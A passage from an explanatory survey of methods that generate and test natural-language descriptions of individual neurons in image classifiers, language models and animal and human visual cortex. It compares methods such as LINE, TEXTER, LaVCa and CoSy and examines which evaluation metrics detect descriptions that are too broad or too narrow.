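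5. Add the concept and its score to the scoreboard, and repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Ask the language model for a concept that summarises the top three, and score that too.
7. Use the concept with the highest score as the neuron's description.

The starting class names also get their scores from generated pictures, so that all the scores are comparable. The table shows part of the scoreboard for one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places.

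| Concept | Source | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pool table | Starting list | 0.88 |
| Dumbbell | Starting list | 0.72 |
| Barbell | Starting list | 0.62 |
| Flat surface | Step 2 of the loop | 0.11 |
| Weightlifting | Step 3 of the loop | 1.46 |
| Iron | Step 6 of the loop | 0.23 |
| Table-based exercise | Summary | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" easily beats the other candidates, and it wasn't among the starting names. But it doesn't explain why the neuron responds more to pool tables than to dumbbells. The neuron may respond to something that gyms and games rooms share, or it may be polysemantic. After finding "weightlifting", the loop kept proposing similar things, such as "heavy bar", and never returned to pool tables. Three of its ten proposals repeated names from the starting list.

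LINE is activation maximisation with words instead of pixels, and it has a similar weakness. With pixels, hill-climbing from a slightly red image produced only a red pepper, even though the neuron responded equally to green ones. The team acknowledges that LINE may likewise explore only one direction for a polysemantic neuron. The scoreboard at least keeps the evidence, so a reader can see that "pool table" came second.

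LINE also can't find a concept that its generator can't draw. When the language model proposed "weighted axis" for this neuron, the resulting pictures didn't show one, so the low score is weak evidence about the neuron. A poor starting list can also make LINE miss a concept. For one feature related to graduation clothes, none of the starting names was close to the right concept, and the loop never found it.

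### How much the loop adds

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with other methods on 100 neurons in each of six combinations of network and training data. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that an image generated from the description activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. They also measured how well the description predicts the neuron's activations across a collection of photographs. Such tests can be applied to descriptions produced by any method.

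| Method | AUC | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best name on the starting scoreboard only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

INVERT chose from the same class names as those on LINE's starting scoreboard, but it used photographs to do so. Describe-and-Dissect captions the parts of images that activate a neuron most and has a language model summarise the captions. A software fault affected its results on the vision transformers.

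Most of LINE's advantage over INVERT comes from its choice of starting name, not from the loop. The best starting name alone gives an AUC of 0.90. On average, the language model supplied the winning description for only a quarter of the neurons, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name. The starting name probably scores this well because LINE chooses it using generated pictures, and the AUC test also uses generated pictures, made with the same image generator. When the team gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell to 0.93, still well above the other methods.

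The correlations are very low for every method. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The test's setup may be partly responsible, since CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19 on one of these networks in Oikarinen and Weng's version of the test. But a description can produce pictures that excite a neuron and still do little to predict its response to ordinary photographs. Joining LINE's top three concepts with "and" improved the correlation, from 0.057 to 0.097 for one network. The team didn't adopt this as the main method because the combined descriptions can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

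### Translating a synthesised image into phrases

MILAN, MAIA and LINE describe one neuron at a time. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* instead describes the group of neurons that contributed most to a particular decision. Its method, TEXTER, first gives each neuron in a layer a score for its contribution to the chosen class:

sⱼ = zⱼ × average of ∂F/∂zⱼ

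Here zⱼ is the activation of neuron j for the photograph, and F is the network's output for the class. The program scales all the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values in 100 steps, calculates at each step how much the output would change with zⱼ, and averages the results. It then does the following:

1. Keep the six neurons with the highest scores.
2. Use MACO to synthesise one image that maximises the sum of their activations.
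3. Run this image through the classifier and convert its features into CLIP's space, using a linear conversion learned from photographs.
4. Compare the result with 130 phrases and keep the three closest.

The phrases are only partly free. For each photograph, one language model supplies 100 phrases about the predicted class, and another, which sees the photograph, supplies 30 more. In one example, a classifier recognised a cat. An older method, which translates the features of the whole photograph, produced "cushions", while TEXTER produced "whisker spots", which are part of the cat.

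The team checked whether the classifier assigned the synthesised images to the same class as the original photographs. ResNet-50 did so for 92% of 1,000 photographs. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, but this rose to 99% when TEXTER used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. The test is useful for judging whether the six elements carry enough information about the class, and single neurons in the transformer apparently don't. It doesn't show that the synthesised image matches what the classifier responded to in the photograph. TEXTER chose the six elements because they raise the output for that class, so an image that excites them strongly should tend to be assigned to it.

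The evidence for the phrases is weaker. The main comparison measured how well they matched TEXTER's own synthesised images, which favours TEXTER because it had chosen its phrases for that match. Even so, its average CLIP similarity for ResNet-50 was only 0.227, compared with 0.205 for phrases picked at random from the same candidates. For a box turtle, TEXTER gave "burrowing behavior" as one explanation of a transformer's decision, which the paper interprets as a sign that the network uses context. But the phrases came from models that had been given the class, so they may have suggested burrowing because turtles burrow. If the classifier had relied on a patch of speckle, the list would probably not have included a phrase for it.

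### From monkey neurons to paragraphs

*Letting the neural code speak* uses digital twins to write and test descriptions of macaque neurons, 438 in V1 and 205 in V4. The procedure has six steps:

1. Use the twins to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, matched for contrast within its receptive field. Keep the 15 most activating photographs and, for neurons active enough to show suppression, the 15 least activating ones.
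2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, write a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Give the model all 15 captions from one end of the range and ask for a single paragraph. It has to cover the features the images share, what can vary, and the typical size, position and colours.
4. Have the model turn the paragraph into 15 prompts that keep the essential features and vary the rest. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, draws one picture for each.
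5. Rotate each picture through a full circle, shift it by up to 1.5% of its width and rescale it by up to 10%. Keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.
6. Compare that response with the neuron's predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The images are captioned first because current models are poor at finding what many images have in common, particularly when it is something like the orientation of an edge, but are good at comparing texts. However, the final description can't include anything the captions leave out. To check the captions, the team had Imagen redraw photographs from their captions. The redrawn pictures were much more similar to their originals than to unrelated photographs, but fine details often changed.

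The V1 descriptions mostly mention oriented edges, how fine a pattern is, and whether a feature is lighter or darker than its background. The V4 descriptions combine shape, colour and texture. The paper acknowledges that none of this is new to neuroscientists, but it considers the V1 results a useful check because the procedure recovered well-known properties that nobody had built in. The check is not completely independent, since a language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of V1.

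### Describing an eye without calling it one

The team instructed the model to describe features in visual terms instead of naming objects. One of the paper's examples is "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" rather than "an eye" (a specular highlight is a reflection of light). The prompt in its appendix includes a similar example, "a thin curved metallic edge" rather than "a tool".

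The two descriptions of the feature lead to different new images. Given "an eye", a generator would probably add eyelids, lashes and perhaps a face, and a strong response wouldn't show which of these mattered. The longer description also covers a wet berry, a black button or a marble. If these excite the neuron, a real eye isn't necessary. One V4 neuron in the study preferred eye-like features surrounded by skin or fur. Pictures made from its description showed round, glossy forms with highlights and produced extreme predicted responses, although they didn't fully reflect the neuron's invariance to background colour.

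A feature doesn't need a one-word name for people to communicate it. A person can recognise "a glossy, dark spherical form" in a new photograph, so it is a usable concept even though no list of objects would include it. But because the instruction required the model to write about shapes and surfaces, the absence of object names in the descriptions isn't evidence that V4 neurons respond to shapes rather than objects. The team developed the prompt by trial and error on a small set of V4 neurons and didn't systematically test how much the descriptions depend on its wording.

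A description in visual terms can also fail to show how the parts combine. The units f, g and h from the earlier example all respond most strongly to a bright spot on a dark disc, so they would receive much the same description. Pictures drawn from it would excite all three, although only h needs both parts. To tell the units apart, someone would have to draw the bright spot or the dark disc alone.

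### How well the new images worked

The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the generated pictures reached the top or bottom 5%, and the top or bottom 1%, of predicted responses to photographs. As a control, the team put randomly chosen photographs through the same search over position, scale and rotation.

| Area and direction | Neurons | Extreme 5% | Control | Extreme 1% | Control |
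|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The team tested suppression only on non-sparse neurons, so those results cover fewer neurons. In V4, the descriptions worked about equally well for excitation and suppression. In V1, they worked for excitation but failed to produce a strongly suppressing picture for 43% of the neurons.

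The team suggests two explanations for the V1 result. Many different patterns may suppress the same V1 neuron, so one paragraph couldn't cover them all. Or the suppressing features may be too fine for current models to describe or draw. The models' imprecision would matter less in V4 if neurons there respond to features that are easier to put into words.

### What the percentages leave open

According to the caption of the results table, a neuron passes if its best generated picture does. With 15 pictures, this rule is generous, because the best of 15 random photographs would reach the top 5% for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without any rotation. The control figure is only 8.8%, so the team can't have scored the control this way. Another caption in the paper describes the responses as medians. If the team used medians for both the descriptions and the control, the comparison is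 fair, and the descriptions did better than the best-picture rule suggests. If it used the best picture only for the descriptions, the table exaggerates the gap.

The results for the extreme 1% are less sensitive to this problem. The best of 15 random photographs would reach the top 1% for about 14% of neurons. The search would raise this percentage, but probably not to the 84.4% reported for V4. The V1 suppression result is harder to assess, because 56.6% would be barely better than chance under the best-picture rule.

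The search makes the test easier to pass, especially for V1. The team included it because the models reliably describe what excites a neuron but often get its place, scale or orientation wrong, and the generator cannot draw an edge at exactly the right angle. Since the program tries every rotation, a description of vertical edges can pass as easily as a correct one for a neuron that prefers horizontal edges. Orientation matters in V1, where Hubel and Wiesel's cell responded to a slit of light at one orientation but not at another. The 96.1% for V1 is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions get the orientation right. The search allowed only small shifts and changes of scale, so the test is stricter about position and size.

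Reaching the top 5% is also easier than matching the neuron's preferred images. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, whereas the description came from 15. According to the paper, a direct comparison with those 15 would be a stronger test.

The twins predicted all the responses to the generated pictures, which no monkey saw. The team kept only neurons whose responses the twins predicted well enough, about half of those recorded in V4. Neurons with complicated preferences may be both harder to predict and harder to describe. If so, the results overestimate how many V4 neurons people could describe in words.

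Every stage also depends on similar images. The photographs came from ImageNet, and the team notes that the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 twin overlap heavily with it. All of these systems are likely to handle features common in such photographs easily, so their agreement could be mistaken for evidence about the neuron. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random photographs also came from ImageNet and went through the same twins without producing the same effect. It is still unknown whether the descriptions would hold for drawings, scientific images or artificial patterns.

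### What gets lost in the words

The team also tested whether neurons with similar preferences get similar descriptions. For each pair of neurons, the researchers used the twins to predict the neural activity evoked by each neuron's top photographs, and measured how similar that activity was. They then measured the pair's similarity in other ways, for example by comparing the captions. The table shows how strongly each of these other measures correlated with the similarity in neural activity.

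| What the researchers compared | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs, using an image network | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Their captions | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| The short descriptions | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| New pictures drawn from the descriptions | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Replacing the photographs with captions loses information in both areas. Reducing the captions to one paragraph loses much more information in V1, but almost no more in V4. This fits the idea that words describe V4's features better than V1's, although the captions may already have omitted some of what matters in V4.

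Images generated from the descriptions alone agreed with neural activity better than the descriptions themselves did. The descriptions must therefore contain more visual information than a comparison of their texts reveals. Two descriptions can use different words for features that look alike when drawn.

### Captions for parts of the human brain

Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2025), in *LaVCa*, used a similar chain of models to describe the human visual cortex. They worked with functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood flow and divide the brain into small cubes called voxels. Four people had each seen 10,000 photographs three times while in the scanner. The method produces a caption for each voxel:

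1. Learn to predict the voxel's response as a weighted sum of CLIP's features for the photographs.
2. Use the weights to rank about 1.7 million other photographs, and keep those with the highest predicted responses.
3. Write a short caption for each of these photographs.
4. Have GPT-4o extract keywords that the captions share, and discard those that don't match the voxel's weights.
5. Combine the remaining keywords into one sentence.

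Unlike the test on monkey neurons, this evaluation used measured brain activity. Matsuyama and colleagues set aside 1,000 photographs per person and calculated how similar each photograph's caption was to a voxel's caption. They used the similarity to predict how the voxel would rank the photographs by response, then compared that ranking with the one from its actual responses. The table shows the average rank correlation across the four people, for the 5,000 voxels per person that were easiest to predict in training.

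| Captions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| LaVCa, five keywords | 0.264 |
| LaVCa, one keyword | 0.228 |
| BrainSCUBA, an earlier captioning method | 0.226 |
| LaVCa captions shuffled between voxels | 0.036 |

The captions contain information about individual voxels, but a correlation of 0.264 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranks. Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect caption would give a correlation well below 1. This result isn't comparable to the 96.1% for V4, because Matsuyama and colleagues predicted responses to ordinary photographs, whereas the other team only tried to produce extreme responses. LaVCa also did better than BrainSCUBA when Matsuyama's team turned each voxel's caption into a picture and compared pictures instead of sentences, so the improvement isn't just due to wording.

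LaVCa with one keyword did no better than the earlier method, so the whole improvement comes from using several keywords. One word is apparently not enough for most voxels. The captions also differ within regions known for a single category. In a region associated with faces, some voxels got captions about eyes, tongues or smiles, and others got captions about animals. When the researchers shuffled the captions among this region's voxels, the average correlation fell from 0.095 to 0.028. In a region associated with places, it fell only from 0.213 to 0.151, so another voxel's caption still worked fairly well there.

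Some captions combine several things, such as "A food packaging features a smiling person and a cartoon character". Matsuyama and colleagues conclude that single voxels can encode several distinct concepts. The method encourages this result by combining up to five keywords into a sentence, which adds a relationship between them that the voxel may not need. Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Can neurons speak?* that each voxel combines the activity of roughly ten thousand to a million neurons. A response to packaging and a response to smiling people could come from different cells in the same voxel, so a voxel with several concepts is not evidence of polysemantic neurons.

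Marin-Llobet and colleagues produced text from the activity of individual cells in mice, but the text describes the scene the mouse is watching at a particular moment, not what a cell generally prefers. Their program converts the activity of a group of cells into the kind of image features that a captioning model normally receives, and the model then writes a sentence. With about ten neurons, the sentences matched the scene no better than a random caption would. Doing better took about 30 neurons from V1, or about 100 when the cells came from all the recorded areas. A fluent sentence about a scene can therefore depend on many neurons without showing what any one of them responds to.

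## Testing whether a description is correct

Pictures drawn from the descriptions of monkey neurons usually produced extreme predicted responses, so the descriptions passed one test. People checked Network Dissection's labels in the other direction, by judging whether a label fitted the regions that excited a neuron most. A correct description has to pass both tests, which means that it should fit the images that excite the neuron and that other images fitting it should also excite the neuron.

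### Why one direction isn't enough

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and 90 of those 100 show dogs. "Dog" is a poor description if many more than 90 of the other 9,900 photographs show dogs, because the neuron then fails to fire on most of the dog photographs.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| No dog | 10 | 8,990 | 9,000 |
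| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

"Dog" fits 90% of the photographs that excite the neuron, but only 9% of the dog photographs excite it. A photograph of a dog is still about 80 times as likely to excite the neuron as one without a dog, so the description is somewhat informative, but it is too broad. If 85 of the 90 dog photographs that excite the neuron show curly coats, and the whole collection contains 100 photographs of curly-coated dogs, then "curly-coated dog" fits 85% of the photographs that excite the neuron, and 85% of the curly-coated dog photographs excite it.

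A description can also be too narrow. If a neuron fires on all dogs and cats, every photograph of a cat will excite it, but the description "cat" leaves out the dogs.

The usual names for the two percentages are recall and precision. If we treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, recall is the share of the neuron's strong responses that the description covers (90% for "dog"), and precision is the share of images fitting the description that excite the neuron (9%). Some papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept instead, which swaps the names. For example, what Gale and colleagues called precision is recall here.

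### Testing on existing photographs

The most common test is to show people a neuron's most-activating images and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so if the images show dogs, "animal" would pass at least as easily as "dog".

A fuller test uses photographs from across the neuron's activation range, preferably ones that were not used to write the description. Researchers record which photographs fit the description and correlate this with the neuron's activations. Human judgements make this test expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people judge every photograph in a collection would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron.

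Raters also make mistakes. In a small trial with five neurons, online raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 photographs fit a description, a single rater with this error rate would correctly accept 87 of them and wrongly accept about 1,290 others.

To reduce the number of ratings needed, the team showed people mainly photographs that strongly excited the neuron and that an image-text model rated as likely to fit the description. They gave less weight to the kinds of photograph they had oversampled, so that the oversampling would not bias the estimate. This method was about as accurate as random sampling with about a thirtieth as many photographs. Combining the raters' answers with an estimate of how often raters are wrong reduced the number of ratings by a further factor of about five.

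In the team's large comparison, Linear Explanations gave the best descriptions overall, ahead of newer methods based on language models. Two of the researchers had developed Linear Explanations, which focuses on the whole range of activations and so suits a test based on correlation.

### Close alternatives

Random photographs rarely reveal that a description is slightly wrong. Deciding between "dog" and "curly-coated dog" requires images of dogs with smooth coats. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) looks for such images automatically. For each image that strongly excites a neuron, it finds similar images that excite the neuron only weakly. A model that handles images and text then receives both sets and describes what is present in the first and absent from the second.

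The method uses these images to write better descriptions, and they are just as useful for testing descriptions. If a description fits both sets equally well, it leaves out what distinguishes them. As with Linear Explanations, this only works if the collection contains suitable images.

### Generating images that fit

An image generator can supply pictures that the collection lacks. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a general test:

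1. Give the description to an image generator and have it make a set of pictures.
2. Run the pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the neuron's activations for the two sets.

The comparison uses two scores. AUC measures how reliably the generated pictures activate the neuron more strongly than the control photographs do, and Zaigrajew and colleagues later used it for LINE. The mean activation difference is the average activation for the generated pictures minus the average for the control photographs, divided by the spread of the control activations.

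Kopf and colleagues checked the test on output neurons in four image classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The generated pictures activated the output neurons about as strongly as real photographs of the same classes did, or slightly more.

These checks show that the test can distinguish a correct name from an unrelated one, but not from a slightly wrong one. They also used only output neurons, which stand for the kinds of object that image generators draw well. The team then tested neurons in the layer before the output, where the correct descriptions are unknown. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the network, compared with 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN's.

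### Descriptions that scored well and were still wrong

Work on language models shows most clearly how misleading a single score can be. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In an earlier test, GPT-4 had used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The paper sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which placed those descriptions among the best 0.6%.

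They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the text that fits it. To test "all", they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test "only", they found text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" didn't respond to "Thursday" in one of the test sentences.

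The original scores were high partly because of how the earlier test chose its ten texts. Five came from the neuron's strongest activations and five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but only a text containing "2001" can show this. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score.

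Among the 300 neurons, the original scores had almost no relation to the new results (a correlation of −0.1). The original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, so they may still separate good descriptions from terrible ones. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as a response, which is a strict standard. Even so, a precision of 0.64 means that more than a third of the text that fitted a typical description did not activate the neuron.

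Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions in the whole set contained the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Descriptions of image neurons can have the same problem. Before testing "birds, especially herons", someone has to decide whether a sparrow fits.

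Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons use the information their descriptions mention. They gave the model a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced some neurons' activations with the ones those neurons had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen based on their descriptions changed the answer no more often than randomly chosen neurons. A description of what activates a neuron can therefore be a poor guide to whether that neuron affects the output.

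### Which measures can detect a wrong description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures that researchers have used or could use to test a description. Nearly all of them use the same two lists, one with the neuron's activation for each input and one recording whether each input fits the description. The measures differ in how they compare the lists, which inputs they include, and whether the second list comes from people, existing labels or a model.

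The team proposed two simple checks. Both start with the correct description of a neuron and make it worse:

1. In the missing labels test, remove half of the inputs that fit the description, chosen at random. The description is now too narrow.
2. In the extra labels test, add random inputs until twice as many fit. The description is now too broad.

A useful measure should give the worse description a lower score. A measure passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by at least 0.001 in more than 90% of cases in every test. The tests covered real units in image and language networks and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows how often the score dropped for real units.

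| Measure | Too narrow | Too broad | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC, using the description to predict the neuron | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| AUC, using the neuron to detect the concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation, with half the inputs from the strongest | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
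| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC, which combines them over all cut-offs | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

Most of the failures occur when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 10 photographs of lighthouses in a collection of 10,000, but its description also covers 10 other photographs, so half of the photographs that fit the description don't excite the neuron. Intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. But accuracy, the share of all photographs for which the prediction is right, falls only to 0.999, because the description is still right about the other 9,990. The first kind of AUC falls only to 0.9995.

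The same thing happens with the "dog" neuron. The description has an accuracy of 91% and an AUC of 0.90, but a correlation of only 0.27. A description that matched no photographs would have an accuracy of 99%, since the neuron is inactive for 99% of them.

The checks also explain the misleading scores that Huang and colleagues found. When half the texts in a sample are those that activate the neuron most strongly, correlation behaves much like recall, so it doesn't penalise descriptions that are too broad.

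Tests that generate images have the opposite weakness. CoSy's AUC measures how well the neuron detects the concept, so it often can't show that a description is too narrow. If a neuron responds equally to all dogs, pictures of poodles will excite it as much as pictures of dogs in general, so "poodle" and "dog" get the same score. LINE's AUC of 0.95 therefore doesn't show how much of each neuron's behaviour its descriptions cover. Tests that use pictures generated from descriptions of monkey neurons have the same limitation, as does MAIA when it tests a guess only with new examples of that guess.

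Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of test. People can judge whether the description fits the images that excite the neuron, and generated images can show whether images that fit the description excite the neuron. The F1 score of the two results is high only if both are high.

Even with a measure that passes the checks, a lenient cut-off can let through a poor label. Intersection over union passes, and it correctly gives "dog" a low score of 90/1,010, or about 0.09, but Network Dissection's cut-off would still accept the label.

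The team also compared the measures on units whose correct description is known, mostly output neurons. They tested whether each measure scored correct descriptions higher than incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88. Intersection over union and F1 both scored 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision had failed the missing labels test, so a biased measure can still work fairly well when few of the alternatives are narrower versions of the right answer. The team notes that results may differ for neurons in earlier layers.

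### Units whose function is known

For most neurons, nobody knows the correct description, so researchers can't tell whether a method found it. To avoid this problem, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built more than 2,000 artificial functions for *FIND* (2023) and asked language models to work out what each one did. The functions operate on numbers, strings of letters or words, and none uses images.

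The functions most like neurons return high values for words related to a hidden concept. In one example, where the concept was "road transport", an agent based on GPT-4 could test any words. It found that "car" and "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost 0, and concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This description is close but too broad, because it includes trains.

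A second language model tests a description by using it to choose which of three words the function responds to. For a function about Greek mythology, the choices might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". The wrong answers come from other functions, so they are often unrelated to the right one. The description "ground transportation" would probably pass this test, but it might fail if the model had to choose between "bus" and "train".

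Even with this fairly lenient test, the GPT-4 agent succeeded on only 56% of the functions with hidden concepts when it had to choose all the words itself, compared with 89% when it started with ten examples, two of them related to the concept. Without examples, the language models tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders or to The New York Times. Across the benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

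Researchers can tell whether a description of an artificial function is wrong, and how, because someone wrote the function's rule. A trained neuron may not follow any rule that people would think to write. Success on FIND is therefore better evidence that a method can find a simple description than that real neurons have one.

### Select, hypothesise and verify

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made testing part of the process of describing a neuron. Their method has three steps:

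1. **Select.** Keep neurons that respond much more strongly to some photographs than to most. The team compared the activation at the 99th percentile with the median and required the first to be at least ten times the second. For each neuron that passes, take the 20 most-activating photographs.
2. **Hypothesise.** Crop each photograph to the region that excites the neuron most, and group similar crops together. For each group, use an image-text model to pick the two best-matching concepts from a list.
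3. **Verify.** Have an image generator draw pictures of each concept, and calculate the activation rate, which is the share of pictures that excite the neuron more than 99% of ordinary photographs do. Discard concepts with a below-average rate.

For one neuron in ResNet-18, the second step produced two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Both seemed plausible from the photographs, but the activation rate was 26% for pictures of the beards and 98% for pictures of the coat, so the method kept only the second description.

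On the layer before the output in ResNet-50, the paper's method had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the other methods. The paper summarises this as an improvement of about 1.5-fold. But its method discards concepts with low activation rates before calculating the average. If four concepts have rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, their average is 60%. Discarding the two below average raises it to 85% without improving any of the descriptions.

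The paper doesn't say whether the other methods' descriptions went through the same filter. Without the third step, the team's method scored 72.9%. If the other methods' results were unfiltered, this is the fairer figure to compare with 57.9%, and filtering accounts for almost half of the reported advantage. The first step may also raise the method's score, because it removes neurons without a clear preference, which are probably the hardest to describe.

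Discarding a description that fails is still sensible, as long as the results also include the number of neurons and concepts that remain. But the activation rate measures only precision, so a description that covers one small part of what excites a neuron can pass. Discarding a concept can also leave a group of strongly activating photographs with no description.

### What a failed test means

If pictures made from a description don't excite the neuron, the description may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the wrong thing. MILAN's descriptions included abstract phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and Kopf and colleagues think their generator's difficulty with such phrases contributed a good deal to MILAN's low scores. Scores also tended to be lower in earlier layers, where neurons often respond to simple patterns that are hard to describe and to draw.

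A network may also respond differently to generated pictures than to real ones, even when they show the right thing. Ji and colleagues tried their method on a network trained on satellite images, which differed visibly from the generated pictures in viewpoint and texture. The average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network of the same design trained on ordinary photographs of places. CLIP-Dissect's rate was also lower for the satellite network, at 43% compared with 57%.

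To find out whether the generator is responsible, researchers can repeat the test with real photographs. People who don't know the neuron's activations would first check that both the photographs and the generated pictures fit the description.

| Photographs that fit | Generated pictures that fit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Excite the neuron | Excite the neuron | The earlier failure came from pictures that didn't fit |
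| Excite the neuron | Don't excite it | The network responds differently to generated pictures |
| Don't excite it | Excite the neuron | The generator adds something the description doesn't mention |
| Don't excite it | Don't excite it | The description is wrong or too broad |

The description "white areas" would be easy to test with real photographs, since many contain snow, paper or white walls. If these don't excite the neuron either, a better image generator won't make the description correct.

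Reporting several scores separately also helps to locate a failure. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of features in language models, gives four scores and warns that methods relying on one measure can produce misleading descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which uses these scores, explains that one is based on newly generated text, two on existing text, and one on how the model's output changes when someone amplifies or removes the feature. If a description scores well on existing text but badly on generated text, that points to a problem with the generated text.

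When a description fails, it is harder to tell whether the description is bad or no short phrase fits the neuron. Finding a better phrase that passes in both directions settles the matter, but a series of failed phrases doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers could compare two groups of people. The first group sees many images with the neuron's activations, predicts its response to new images, including close alternatives, and writes descriptions of the neuron. The second group makes the same predictions from those descriptions alone.

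If the first group does well and the second does badly, people can recognise the feature but haven't managed to put it into words. If both groups do badly, the neuron may respond to several unrelated things or to a pattern people don't notice. The next step would be to test whether sparse features or other directions in the same layer are easier to predict. A longer description might also work, but it needs testing on new images, because a list of everything in the original images would fit those images perfectly.

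## From what excites a neuron to what role it plays

A description that passes in both directions shows when a neuron is active, but not what its activity does. Later layers may not use the activity at all, or may use it only in combination with other neurons or as evidence against an answer. Huang and colleagues found that neurons in GPT-2 XL chosen for their descriptions usually affected the answer no more than random ones did.

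### Three neurons that respond to fur

Suppose an image classifier has three neurons, u, v and w, in the layer before the output. Each has an activation of 1 when an image shows fur and 0 when it doesn't. They have the same preferred images, and "fur" is a correct description of all three. The rest of the network adds 1 to the score for "dog", which is

dog = 2u − 2v + 0w + 1

The table shows what happens to this score for a picture of fur when someone switches off one neuron.

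| Neuron switched off | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| u | −1 |
| v | 3 |
| w | 1 |

Activity in u is evidence for "dog", activity in v is evidence against it, and activity in w has no effect. The three neurons differ only in their outgoing weights. Real neurons with the same preferred images usually differ in their weaker responses, so their effects wouldn't cancel out as neatly as those of u and v do here.

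One neuron can also have opposite effects on two outputs. A neuron that responds to fur might raise the score for "dog" and lower the score for a hairless breed. Similarly, the coloured patch in the skin-lesion test by Hesse and colleagues counted for "benign" and against "malignant".

With another layer in between, a neuron's effect can depend on what else is in the image. Let s be the activation of a neuron that responds to snouts, and let a later neuron calculate r = max(0, u + s − 1). For a fur coat, u is 1 and s is 0, so r is 0 and stays 0 if u is set to 0. For a dog with its snout showing, u and s are both 1, so r is 1, and setting u to 0 reduces r to 0.

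*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, and argues that the weights are what researchers ultimately need to understand. Researchers can read the effect of a neuron just before the output directly from its weights. An earlier neuron affects the output through many paths, so researchers more often study it by ablation, which means switching it off.

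### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

In 2018, two teams used ablation to test whether neurons with clear preferences matter more than others, and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

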